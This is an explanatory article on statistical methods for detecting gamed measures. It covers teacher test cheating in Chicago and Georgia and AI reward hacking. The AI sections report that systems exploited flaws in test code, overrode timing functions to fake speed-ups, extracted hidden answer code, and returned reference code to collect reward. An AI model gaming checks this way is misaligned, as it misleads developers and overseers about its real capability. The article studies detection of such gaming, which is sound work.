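# Statistical warning signs that a measure is being gamed

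## What makes a result suspicious

Gaming a measure means raising the result without making the improvement it is meant to show. A measure here is any number that someone's reward depends on, such as a school's average test score, a company's reported profit or the speed of a program that an AI system has written. Gaming ranges from outright cheating, such as a teacher altering pupils' answer sheets, to milder conduct, such as drilling a class on the few questions that come up every year. People and AI systems that game a number skip the work that would normally produce it, and this often leaves statistical traces. Investigators in education, accounting and machine learning have developed methods for finding these traces, which are evidence of gaming but seldom proof.

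In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and rewrite kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic behind machine learning on graphics chips. CUDA is the platform on which programmers write kernels for Nvidia's chips. Sakana timed each kernel against the same operation in PyTorch, a standard software library, on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench test set. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times over all 250 tasks, and of 1.52 times on the 186 where the system at least matched PyTorch. On the project page, Lange and colleagues gave far larger headline speed-ups, of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. Outside analysts tried and failed to verify the claims, and Sakana apologised within days. According to the company's statement,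 quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the system had found a memory exploit in the test code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

The corrected speed-ups are modest. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. This was a new run, not a rescoring of the February results. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports an independent check of the February kernels. For each of 59 tasks, a language model reviewed the fastest kernel in Sakana's public archive, and moved on to the next-fastest whenever it found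 gaming or a program that only called library routines. The 52 kernels that passed averaged 1.13 times PyTorch's speed, according to Sakana's timings.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had a related problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the tasks disallowed, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) usually scores such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) but left no data on several informative long tasks. METR regards none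 of the three as a robust measurement. It has since added much longer tasks to its test suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### Comparing a result with its baseline

Before calling a result too good, an investigator needs a baseline, the pattern of results expected from honest performance. The baseline may come from similar performers, the same performer's past, or a physical limit. METR used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, despite the 270-hour figure.

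The usual yardstick for distance from a baseline is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. Take an invented school district in which honest schools gain 2 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. One school gains 14 points. Its distance from the baseline is

z = (14 − 2) / 3 = 4 standard deviations.

If honest gains follow a bell curve, about 3 honest schools in 100,000 would do this well in a given year.

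The district now has to decide which schools to investigate. It could set a threshold at 3 standard deviations, here a gain of 11 points, and flag every school above it. A flag is a reason to investigate a school but does not prove that it cheated. If a flagged school is honest, the flag is a false positive. A school that altered answer sheets but gained only 10 points would be missed, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 2 standard deviations, a gain of 8 points, would catch that school but raise the share of honest schools flagged from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 44.

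These rates depend on an accurate baseline. Real results often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so honest schools may cross the threshold more often than the calculation implies. If some schools in the baseline were gaming, their results raise both the average and the spread, which makes the threshold too lenient. Small samples and noisy tests can also produce large apparent gains. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, a model only two months older. However, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent leap could have been partly or wholly noise.

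### Why size alone is weak evidence

A gain of four standard deviations makes an ordinary year a poor explanation. The school may still have had an extraordinary one: a much better way of teaching, say, or an influx of stronger pupils. An anomaly signal is a feature of the data that is much more likely if gaming occurred than if it did not. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | gaming) / P(signal | honest performance)

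The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a signal if gaming occurred, divided by the probability of seeing it if the performance was honest. A ratio near 1 means the signal carries almost no information about gaming, however strange it looks.

Suppose that half of the district's gaming schools gain 14 points or more, and so do half of the schools with a real breakthrough. A gain that large distinguishes both groups from ordinary schools, but the ratio between the two groups is 1, so it doesn't help the district tell them apart. The district then tests the same pupils a year later. If the gain disappears in 8 out of 10 gaming schools and 2 out of 10 schools with a real breakthrough, the ratio for a disappearing gain is 4, which is some evidence of gaming. How strongly the district should suspect gaming also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which gaming occurred.

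Two kernels from Sakana's corrected paper show that the size of a speed-up reveals little about its cause. Lange and colleagues list a 51-fold speed-up for multiplying a matrix by a diagonal one, an operation that had also featured among the February headlines. The new kernel does perform the multiplication, but it looks so fast because the PyTorch version in the task was inefficient. Another task, with a speed-up of almost 124 times, included a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The list contained a single number, whose share is always 1, so the kernel hardcoded that value. Both kernels passed the correctness check, and only reading the code could show that the excess speed in both came from a badly built task.

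The size of a result is close to conclusive only when it exceeds what honest work could achieve. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in question, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, either it has not done the work or the timer is wrong. The probability of getting such a result from honest work, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, is almost zero.

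Few gamed results go that far. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* also tests an automatic detector that flagged any kernel running more than 10% faster than the physical limit, a threshold strict enough to spare honest work. The detector rarely flagged anything, because most gamed kernels were not fast enough to break the limit, but those kernels still distorted the results badly. In one configuration, the average speed-up was 2.85 times after gamed kernels and kernels that only called library routines were filtered out. Without filtering it would have been 5.34 times, and gaming accounted for most of the difference.

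### Four kinds of trace

Investigators therefore look for features that honest success would not normally produce, and consider them alongside size. These features fall into four broad kinds.

A gain is suspicious if it is implausibly large given the baseline or if it does not last. The second sign is often more useful, because a real skill should survive a change of test. Lange and colleagues timed their kernels on input sizes not used in the search. Kernels for some simple operations lost much of their advantage, while one for a more complex operation kept it. Such a loss can occur without gaming, since a program or a pupil may simply have learned something too narrow.

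In other cases the total looks plausible but the details are suspicious. For example, several pupils in one class may give the same wrong answers to the same run of questions, which rarely happens when pupils answer honestly. Economists looked for this pattern in Chicago classrooms.

A third warning sign is that quantities that normally move together stop doing so. A company's profit may grow for years while the cash coming in does not. With AI-written kernels, the measured runtime can stop matching the work done. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures kernels against hardware limits, flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. In 134 of them, the program had overridden the timing functions to report artificially short runtimes.

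Finally, a distribution can have a suspicious shape even when no single result looks odd. If far more companies report a tiny profit than a tiny loss, some of them have probably adjusted their figures to avoid showing a loss. This pattern, with too many results just past a target and too few just short of it, is called bunching. It can show that some companies gamed the measure, but it gives little help in identifying which ones.

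### How a model learns from a score

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the process of adjusting them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. A recorded attempt is called a rollout. A training curve plots the average reward at each training step, and developers normally read a rising curve as a sign that the model is learning.

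The quality that developers want is often hard to score directly, so they train on a stand-in called the proxy reward. For kernel-writing models, the proxy has often been the speed-up over existing code. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes raw speed-up as an unreliable proxy for code quality because some operations are much easier to accelerate than others. To check the proxy, developers can keep a reference reward, a separate, more trusted score that they don't use to train the model. It might come from human graders or from tasks held back from the model. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses held-back tasks to find cases where an agent's proxy score improves while its performance on more realistic tests stays flat or gets worse.

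That divergence is the mark of reward hacking, a form of gaming in which a model in training earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. Some researchers use the term more widely. *EvilGenie* (2025), for example, applies it to coding agents tested after training. AI systems can also game a measure without reinforcement learning. The AI CUDA Engineer left its language models unchanged. It kept kernels that passed the checks and showed the models a selection, ranked by speed, as examples for the next round, which was enough to favour exploits.

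Reinforcement learning can amplify a rare exploit very quickly. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write kernels. In early experiments, a small model often returned the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. According to the researchers, when a model cannot yet write a correct kernel, its hacked attempts are likely to be the only ones that earn any reward. Their training method also judged each attempt relative to the others in its group. Suppose one attempt in eight earns a reward of 1 through a hack and the other seven earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the hack scores roughly 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would have scored only 1 standard deviation above the average, and training would have reinforced each one much less strongly.

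The researchers switched to a more capable model, which could solve more of the tasks honestly. It still collected reward for little work by rewriting the simple operations in a task and leaving the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations.

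## Test-score jumps and answer patterns in Chicago classrooms

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt set out a method for detecting teachers and school administrators who cheat on their pupils' tests. It combines two signals, a jump in a class's scores followed by a fall and answers that its pupils would be unlikely to give on their own. They used the method to estimate how common cheating was in Chicago's public schools. They also had an unusual chance to check it, because the school district agreed to retest more than 100 classes under close supervision.

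Every May, Chicago pupils took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam with one reading section and three maths sections. Each section had 30 to 60 questions and no penalty for guessing. Jacob and Levitt had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000, along with each pupil's classroom, background, and earlier and later scores. The data covered about 1,000 classes per grade each year, or more than 40,000 in all. They dropped classes with fewer than ten pupils with usable data, because the method has little statistical power in small groups.

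Staff had the opportunity to cheat. Schools received the exams one or two weeks early, and third-grade teachers supervised their own pupils. After the test, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. The motive to cheat grew stronger in 1996, when the district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Soon afterwards, the district also stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score.

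Jacob and Levitt never saw the answer sheets, so they could not count erasures or tell whether a teacher changed the sheets, gave out answers during the test or taught from a leaked copy. In many classes almost every pupil ended the test with a long run of the same letter, which suggests that the teacher had filled in the blanks. Jacob and Levitt left this practice out. A teacher could reply that pupils had been told to guess "C" if they ran out of time, and Jacob and Levitt considered filling in blanks different in kind from changing wrong answers to right ones.

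*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt 2002), a longer working-paper version, prints the full answers of two classes that took the same exam. In the suspected class, 15 of the 23 pupils gave the same nine answers in a row, three of them wrong. Scores are in grade equivalents, a scale on which a typical pupil gains one point per school year. The suspected class's average rose from 4.1 to 5.8, then slipped to 5.5 the following year. The pupils who shared the block of answers made enormous gains and then fell back, while the few others progressed normally. In the other class, the average rose steadily from 4.2 to 5.1 to 6.0, and the most unusual block was six answers long and shared by only two pupils.

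### Gains that disappear

The first indicator measures whether a class had a large gain that did not last. If a teacher altered the answer sheets one year, the same pupils take the next year's test without that help, so their measured progress is very small or negative.

Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against all other classes in the same subject, grade and year. The ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest. They then ranked the gain that the same pupils made in the following year, even though most had moved to different classrooms by then, and combined the two ranks:

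SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

Suppose a class ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next. Its SCORE is 0.95² + 0.90² = 0.9025 + 0.81 = 1.71, out of a possible 2. A second class also ranks at 0.95 but makes an average gain the following year, for a rank of 0.50. Its SCORE is 0.95² + 0.50² = 0.9025 + 0.25 = 1.15. The classes rank the same in the first year, so the difference in SCORE comes entirely from their ranks in the second.

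Squaring the terms gives extra weight to extreme results. If the formula simply added the terms, a class at 0.95 and then 0.45 would tie with a class at 0.75 and then 0.25, at 1.5 each. With squares, the first class scores 1.21 and the second 1.13. Jacob and Levitt reported results using three cutoffs for a high SCORE, the 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles of all classes.

A high SCORE can have innocent causes. Test scores are noisy, so a class that was lucky this year will probably do less well next year (regression to the mean). The pupils may also have started from an artificially low score because they were badly taught or badly tested the year before. Conversely, a cheating teacher can escape notice if next year's teacher also cheats, because the scores stay high. An honest teacher who takes over pupils with inflated scores will appear to have taught them almost nothing.

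Jacob and Levitt argued in *To Catch a Cheat* (Education Next) that fluctuating scores alone do not justify an investigation. They also wanted separate evidence that someone had tampered with the answers.

### Four measures of suspicious answers

All four of the answer measures compare what pupils wrote with what similar pupils would have written. The first three depend on a multinomial logit, a standard statistical model for choices among several options. For each question it estimates the probability that a given pupil will choose A, B, C or D:

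P(answer j) = exp(βⱼ · x) / Σₖ exp(βₖ · x)

Here x stands for the pupil's characteristics, including past and future test scores, and βⱼ is a set of weights for answer j, estimated from other pupils in the same grade and year. The sum in the denominator runs over all four answers, so the probabilities add up to 1. Including future scores gives honest teachers some protection, because if a class really has learned more, its pupils will do well next year too, and the model will give their correct answers a higher probability.

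The first measure is the probability of the least likely block of identical answers in a class. For every run of three to seven consecutive questions, Jacob and Levitt multiplied together the probabilities of the answers that a pupil gave, and then multiplied the results for all pupils who gave the same answers. They kept the lowest figure for each class. Suppose ten strong pupils all answer the first five questions correctly, each with a 90% chance of getting each question right. The probability is 0.9⁵⁰, about 1 in 200. If ten weak pupils give the same answers to the last five questions, with a 30% chance of giving each answer, the probability is 0.3⁵⁰, less than 1 in 10²⁶.

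These figures are not realistic odds, because the calculation assumes that classmates answer independently, when in practice they share a teacher and tend to know the same things. Jacob and Levitt acknowledge this and use the probabilities only to rank classes. The assumption does little harm to the ranking as long as classmates influence each other, or share influences, to about the same extent in every class.

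The second measure is the overall correlation between pupils' answers. It can detect a teacher who avoids long blocks but still pushes many pupils towards the same answers. For each possible answer to a question, Jacob and Levitt added up the differences between what pupils did and what the model predicted. They squared the four totals, added them together and divided by the number of pupils, then averaged the results over all the questions. In a class of 20 where every pupil has a 25% chance of choosing each letter, the result for one question is 0 if five pupils choose each letter, and averages 0.75 if they all guess independently. If all 20 choose B, the total for B is 20 × 0.75 = 15 and the other three totals are −5, so the result is (225 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 20 = 15.

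Honest teaching can also make answers similar, for example when a teacher spends longer on certain topics. The third measure is therefore how much the correlation varies across questions. It is high when pupils agree closely on a few questions but not on many others. On a 40-question test, the figure just described might be 15 for six questions and 0.75 for the other 34, for an average of 2.9. Another class with 2.9 on every question would look equally suspicious on the second measure, but its variance across questions would be 0, compared with about 26 for the first class.

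The fourth measure rises when pupils get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Jacob and Levitt compared each pupil with everyone in the district who had the same total score on the same test. If 90% of those pupils got a question right and this pupil got it wrong, the squared difference is (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. A correct answer would give 0.01. For a hard question that 10% got right, a correct answer gives 0.81 and a wrong one gives 0.01. Jacob and Levitt added up each pupil's squared differences over all questions, subtracted the average for pupils with that total score, and summed the results for the class. A teacher who fills in the difficult final questions but leaves earlier mistakes alone will produce a high figure.

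Finally, Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 on each measure and combined the ranks as they had for SCORE:

ANSWERS = (rank 1)² + (rank 2)² + (rank 3)² + (rank 4)²

The suspected class in the working paper was at about the 99th percentile on all four measures, which gives an ANSWERS value of roughly 3.9 out of 4. The ordinary class was at the 43rd, 49th, 32nd and 17th percentiles, which gives about 0.56.

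Strange answer patterns alone are not enough to show cheating either. In a district with thousands of classes, some will have them by chance and others because of an unusual curriculum. But these causes are largely unrelated to the innocent causes of a temporary jump in scores, so a class with both signals is much harder to explain without cheating.

### Estimating how many classes cheated

Even so, some honest classes will have both signals. To estimate how many classes were cheating, Jacob and Levitt had to work out how many honest ones would exceed both cutoffs, but they had no classes they knew to be honest.

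Jacob and Levitt took their baseline from the middle of the distribution. Cheating pushes a class towards the top on both indicators, so classes with only moderately suspicious answers should include few cheats. In the quarter of classes with the least suspicious answers, 2.3% had a SCORE in the top 5%, according to the working paper. The share was 2.8% in the next quarter and 3.8% in the third. Since 5% of all classes are in the top 5%, the remaining quarter must have averaged about 11%. Most of this rise occurs among the most suspicious classes in that quarter. Jacob and Levitt assumed that, without cheating, the gradual rise in the middle would have continued to the top, and they attributed the excess to cheating.

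In the working paper the calculation is

cheating classes = N_both − N × S × A

where N_both is the number of classes above both cutoffs and N is the number of all classes. S is the probability that an honest class has a high SCORE, and A is the probability that it has a high value of ANSWERS. At the 95th percentile, the middle of the distribution gives S = 0.038 and A = 0.026. Multiplied together, they imply that about 1 honest class in 1,000 would clear both cutoffs on a given subject test. The actual share was more than 1 in 100. (The formula treats the two indicators as unrelated in honest classes, but S and A come from the third quarter of classes, which allows for the slight upward trend.)

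The first of the method's three assumptions, that cheating makes both signals more likely, is easy to accept. The second is that cheating classes would have looked like the others on both signals if they had not cheated. This is less certain, because Jacob and Levitt found more cheating in low-achieving classes, whose honest results may fluctuate differently from the average.

The estimate depends most on the third assumption, that in honest classes the two indicators are related in the same way at the top of the distribution as in the middle. If some honest behaviour produced both very strange answers and short-lived gains, as intensive drilling on a handful of expected questions might, the method would count it as cheating. Any cheats in the middle of the distribution would raise the baseline and make the estimate too low. Jacob and Levitt tried several ways of extending the trend and found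 that the choice made little difference, but none of these could show whether honest classes behave differently at the extremes.

An estimated 1.1% to 2.1% of classes cheated on any one subject test, depending on the cutoffs, and 3.4% to 5.6% cheated on at least one of the four tests in a year. The second range is less than four times the first because many classes appear to have cheated in several subjects. Jacob and Levitt put the overall rate at 4% to 5%, or about 200 classes a year. They regard this as a minimum because their method misses mild cheating and does not test for some kinds at all.

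The choice of cutoff matters much more when judging whether to trust a flag against a particular class. At the 80th percentile, the working paper's figures imply that 2.6% of classes would clear both cutoffs by chance and 2.1% because of cheating, so more than half of the flagged classes would be honest. At the 95th percentile, about 0.1% would be flagged by chance and 1.1% because of cheating, so roughly nine in ten flagged classes would have cheated. A district that wanted to discipline teachers would need the stricter cutoff, although that would miss more of the cheating.

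### Other explanations

The following year's scores also make honest explanations less plausible. Among the 10% of classes with the largest reading gains, those with unsuspicious answers gained 0.59 grade equivalents more than average and lost only 0.11 grade equivalents the following year, keeping 81% of that advantage. According to the working paper, classes with large gains and highly suspicious answers lost most of theirs. Jacob and Levitt did not use the following year's scores to choose the classes for this comparison. The same pattern held among the top 5% and top 1% of gains, so it is unlikely that the suspicious classes fell further only because they had risen further.

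Pupils copying from one another could also produce identical answers. If that were the cause, the same pupils should tend to have suspicious answers year after year. Jacob and Levitt found almost no such persistence in individual pupils. The correlation between one year and the next was 0.01 for unusual blocks of answers and 0.07 for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

They then considered whether a teacher who had spent months on fractions, for example, might be wrongly suspected of cheating because the whole class did well on those questions. If so, the most suspicious questions in a class should test the same skill. These questions were generally no more likely to test the same skill in suspected classes than in others.

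Suspected cheating was also concentrated in particular classes. Compared with a class that had no flags in other subjects, a class flagged in one other subject was about ten times more likely to be flagged in a given subject, and a class flagged in all three others was about 50 times more likely. A teacher who is willing to cheat would be expected to produce this pattern. However, a teacher with unusual methods might also stand out in several subjects, so the pattern is weaker evidence than the loss of gains.

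Suspected cheating varied with incentives, which is harder to attribute to honest teaching. After the 1996 reforms, the rate of suspected cheating on a given test rose in classes with low earlier scores. For a class one standard deviation below the average, it rose by 0.43 percentage points in response to the probation policy and by about 0.65 points when the district stopped promoting pupils automatically, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Higher-achieving classes, which had less to fear from either policy, had no significant increase. Teachers who supervised their own pupils during the test were about 50% more likely to be suspected. Mixed-grade classes were 65% less likely, perhaps because a cheating teacher would have to work with two different sets of correct answers.

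### Simulated cheats and simulated good teachers

Jacob and Levitt could not calculate error rates directly, because they did not know which classes had really cheated. They turned to simulations instead.

In the first, they assigned pupils at random to imaginary classes and ran the same analysis. It found no cheating (the estimated rate was slightly below zero), so the method does not automatically produce evidence of cheating. But pupils in a randomly assembled class have no teacher in common, so the test cannot show how often a real class looks suspicious because of the way its teacher taught.

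For the second set of simulations, they took real fifth-grade results from 1993, when teachers had little reason to cheat, and altered one class at a time. In some runs they changed a block of consecutive answers to the correct ones, as a careless cheat might, and in others they scattered the changes. They also imitated a strong teacher by correcting the easiest questions that pupils had got wrong and letting the pupils keep 80% of the improvement the following year. The table shows the share of classes that exceeded the 95th percentile on both indicators, according to the working paper.

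| Answers changed per pupil | Share of class | Cheat changing a block | Cheat scattering changes | Strong teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 50% | 54.0% | 33.8% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 100% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 17.0% |
| 9 | 100% | 89.5% | 91.4% | 37.5% |

The method is poor at detecting mild cheating. When a teacher changed three answers for a quarter of the class, the method caught about 4% of cases, and even with six answers changed for half the class, it caught fewer than 60%. This is mainly because scores fluctuate so much from year to year. If a class would otherwise have made a small gain, modest cheating may only raise it to an ordinary one, so the class's SCORE does not stand out.

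It is much better at not flagging strong teachers. The published paper puts the false positive rate at 2% when half the class gets six extra answers right, an average improvement of more than half a grade equivalent. A careless cheat was about 20 times as likely as a strong teacher with the same gain to be flagged. This ratio falls as the gains become larger. It is only 2.4 when the whole class gets nine extra answers right, because the strong teacher is then flagged more than a third of the time. Teachers with such gains are the ones a district would least want to accuse, but they would be extremely rare, since gains of well over two grade equivalents occurred in about 1 class in 1,000.

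The false positive rates depend on the assumption that pupils keep 80% of what a strong teacher adds, which is close to the 81% that Jacob and Levitt found among real classes with large gains and unsuspicious answers. If the benefits of good teaching faded faster in some classes, the method would flag more honest teachers than the table indicates. For disciplinary cases, the working paper suggests a stricter rule, such as acting only when a class loses most or all of its gain in the following year. A stricter rule would protect more strong teachers but also miss more cheats.

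### The 2002 retest

A retest can show within weeks whether a gain was real. Chicago used retests in the mid-1980s, when 23 suspect schools did much worse than 17 comparison schools on a second, better-supervised exam. By 2002 the district was retesting about 100 classes a year, first choosing them at random and later focusing on those with the largest gains. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, knew of only one case in ten years that had led to disciplinary action.

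That spring Arne Duncan, the head of the district, invited the two economists to help choose which classes to retest. The budget covered at most 120. Trained staff from the district's accountability office gave the pupils a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely.

Jacob and Levitt could not calculate SCORE because the next year's scores did not yet exist, so they relied on the current year's gain and the answer patterns. From the economists' lists, district staff chose 51 classes with large gains and very suspicious answers, and 21 with suspicious answers but no unusual gain. Jacob and Levitt suspected that teachers in the second group had taught badly and cheated to hide it. The district added four classes after anonymous tips.

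For comparison, staff also retested 17 classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns, which Jacob and Levitt expected to have good teachers, and 24 classes chosen at random. These classes were essential because scores could fall on the retest even without cheating. Proctors told pupils that the retest would not count, so pupils might not have tried as hard, and any group that had done unusually well the first time would probably slip back a little.

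The table shows each group's gain since spring 2001, measured first by the original 2002 test and then by the retest. Gains are in standard score points, and a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Group | Classes | Reading, original test | Reading, retest | Maths, original test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
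| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | 19.4 | not retested | not retested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | 12.2 | – | – |
| All Chicago classes | – | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

Not every class sat both subjects. In the first group, for example, staff retested 39 classes in reading and 36 in maths.

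In the classes with large gains and suspicious answers, the reading gain fell from 28.8 points to 12.6, slightly below the district average. In the "good teacher" classes, it went from 20.6 to 21.1. Randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points, so lack of effort cannot account for the 16.2-point fall in the suspicious classes. Regression to the mean cannot explain much of it either, because the good-teacher classes had also made large gains and kept them.

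The difference appeared across individual classes as well as in the averages. Reading scores fell by more than 7 points in over 80% of the classes with large gains and suspicious answers, but in none of the good-teacher classes. One of the suspicious classes lost 54 points, or about three years' progress. A drop of more than 7 points would therefore have distinguished the two groups very well in this sample. But with only 17 good-teacher classes, the true share of such classes that would fall by more than 7 points could be as high as 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

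The maths results were less clear. The most suspect classes lost 10.7 points on the retest, but their remaining gain of 19.3 points was still above the district average. One reason is that staff retested all three maths sections even when Jacob and Levitt suspected cheating in only one. Another is that Jacob and Levitt had selected classes partly for their large gains, without the next year's scores to show which gains would last. Some of these classes had probably made real progress, whether or not they had also cheated.

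If the district had continued to retest only the classes with the largest gains, it would probably have missed most of the classes with suspicious answers but ordinary gains. Once the retest had removed the apparent help, these classes had made only about half a year's progress in reading. None of the four classes named in anonymous tips would have qualified for the suspect groups. They lost an average of 6.8 points, more than the randomly chosen classes, but four classes are too few for a firm conclusion.

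Another advantage of retesting over answer patterns is that it directly measures whether pupils can repeat the result and requires no assumptions about how a teacher cheated. It still cannot identify who cheated. In at least two schools, the retests pointed to cheating by administrators rather than by individual teachers.

### Which patterns predicted a fall

Jacob and Levitt also used the retest to compare the four answer measures, which they had weighted equally. They related each class's score change to its answer patterns using regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others constant. Scores in classes in the top 1% on the combined measure fell 14.2 points more than scores in classes below the 90th percentile. Scores in classes between the 90th and 98th percentiles fell only 4.3 points more, so most of the useful information was in the highest values of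 the combined measure.

The best single predictor of a fall in scores was a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Scores in classes in the top 1% on this measure fell by about 10 points more than in classes with lower values, with the other measures held constant. High overall correlation predicted an extra fall of 5 to 6 points. Identical blocks of answers, the most visually striking pattern, predicted only 3 to 4 points. Uneven correlation had no statistically significant effect. Jacob and Levitt concluded that future versions of the method should give more weight to the hard-and-easy measure and less or none to uneven correlation.

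They also found that counting how many measures were extreme worked better than combining the ranks into one total. Scores in classes in the top 1% on all four measures fell 21.1 points more than scores in classes below the 90th percentile on every measure. Suspicious answers in other subjects added relatively little. Because most of the retested classes had been chosen for their extreme answers, these weights might not work as well in ordinary classrooms, and the economists advise caution in applying them more widely.

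The district investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than one grade equivalent on average, visiting the schools and examining erasures on the original answer sheets. The investigations were still under way when *Catching Cheating Teachers* appeared in December 2002. By August 2003, Jacob and Levitt reported, the district had used the retest results to begin disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff. In *Education Next*, they mention a preliminary analysis of the 2003 tests that suggested cheating had declined, although the same drop would appear if some cheaters had learned to avoid the signals.

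## Erasures and pass marks in school examinations

In Chicago, investigators examined erasures only after a retest had cast doubt on a class. Testing companies can also start with the erasures, because the machines that score multiple-choice answer sheets can detect them. Erasure analysis identifies classes with unusually many changes from wrong to right answers. In Atlanta it led to a state investigation that found cheating in 44 schools, but in Washington, DC, similar evidence led to inquiries that were much less conclusive.

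### From pencil marks to a flag

The testing company CTB/McGraw-Hill scored the exams in both places. Its scanners graded the darkness of every pencil mark from 0 to 15, according to a company interview attached to Anderson (2013), *Closing Memorandum for File 11-000491*, the record of a federal inquiry in Washington. The scanners treated a mark of 5 or more as an answer, a 4 as an erasure and anything fainter as noise. If the correct answer was C, and a sheet had a 4 at B and a 12 at C, the software counted one wrong-to-right change.

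The company then averages these changes over each class and compares the result with the average for all pupils in the state who took the same test. For Georgia's statewide test in spring 2009, the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Statewide Analysis* (2010) gives the rule for flagging a class:

class average > μ + 3σ / √n

Here μ is the state average per pupil, σ is the standard deviation among individual pupils and n is the number of pupils in the class. The standard error, σ / √n, measures how much the averages of classes of that size would vary by chance.

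Class averages vary less than individual counts because pupils who erase a lot are offset by classmates who erase little. In fourth-grade maths, Georgia's pupils averaged 1.87 wrong-to-right changes, with a standard deviation of 2.44. A pupil with five changes was unremarkable, since at least one in ten had that many. For a class of 25, the standard error is 2.44 / 5 = 0.49, so the threshold of three standard errors above the state average is 1.87 + 3 × 0.49 = 3.3 changes per pupil. A class averaging five would be more than six standard errors above the state average. In a class of nine, where a few pupils have more influence, the threshold rises to 4.3.

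If pupils' counts were independent and followed a bell curve, about 1 honest class in 740 would exceed the threshold. Neither condition holds exactly, and most pupils make few changes while a handful make dozens, so this figure is only approximate, especially for small classes. In a class of 20, one pupil who filled in the wrong rows and then corrected 40 answers could push an otherwise average class over the threshold. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement therefore tells investigators in its training material to check whether most of the class had many changes or only a few pupils did.

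As in Chicago, classmates' results are also not independent, for example because a teacher may have taught the whole class to go back and check its work. If ρ is the correlation between the counts of two classmates, the true standard error is

(σ / √n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even a weak correlation matters. If ρ is 0.05, the second factor for a class of 25 is √2.2, or about 1.48, so a class at the threshold is only about two true standard errors above average. About 1 honest class in 46 would exceed that threshold, compared with about 1 in 160 for classes of ten. The company intended the rule to be equally strict for large and small classes, but with this correlation it no longer is.

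### Georgia's 2009 test

The Georgia analysis covered 152,986 classrooms in 1,857 schools, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. (The total appears to count a class once for each of the three subjects.) CTB flagged about 4% of the classrooms, or roughly 6,000. If pupils' erasures were independent of one another, chance would have produced about 200 flags. The excess is too large to be chance, but a correlation of 0.05 between classmates' erasures could account for about half of it, so it can't be used as an estimate of cheating.

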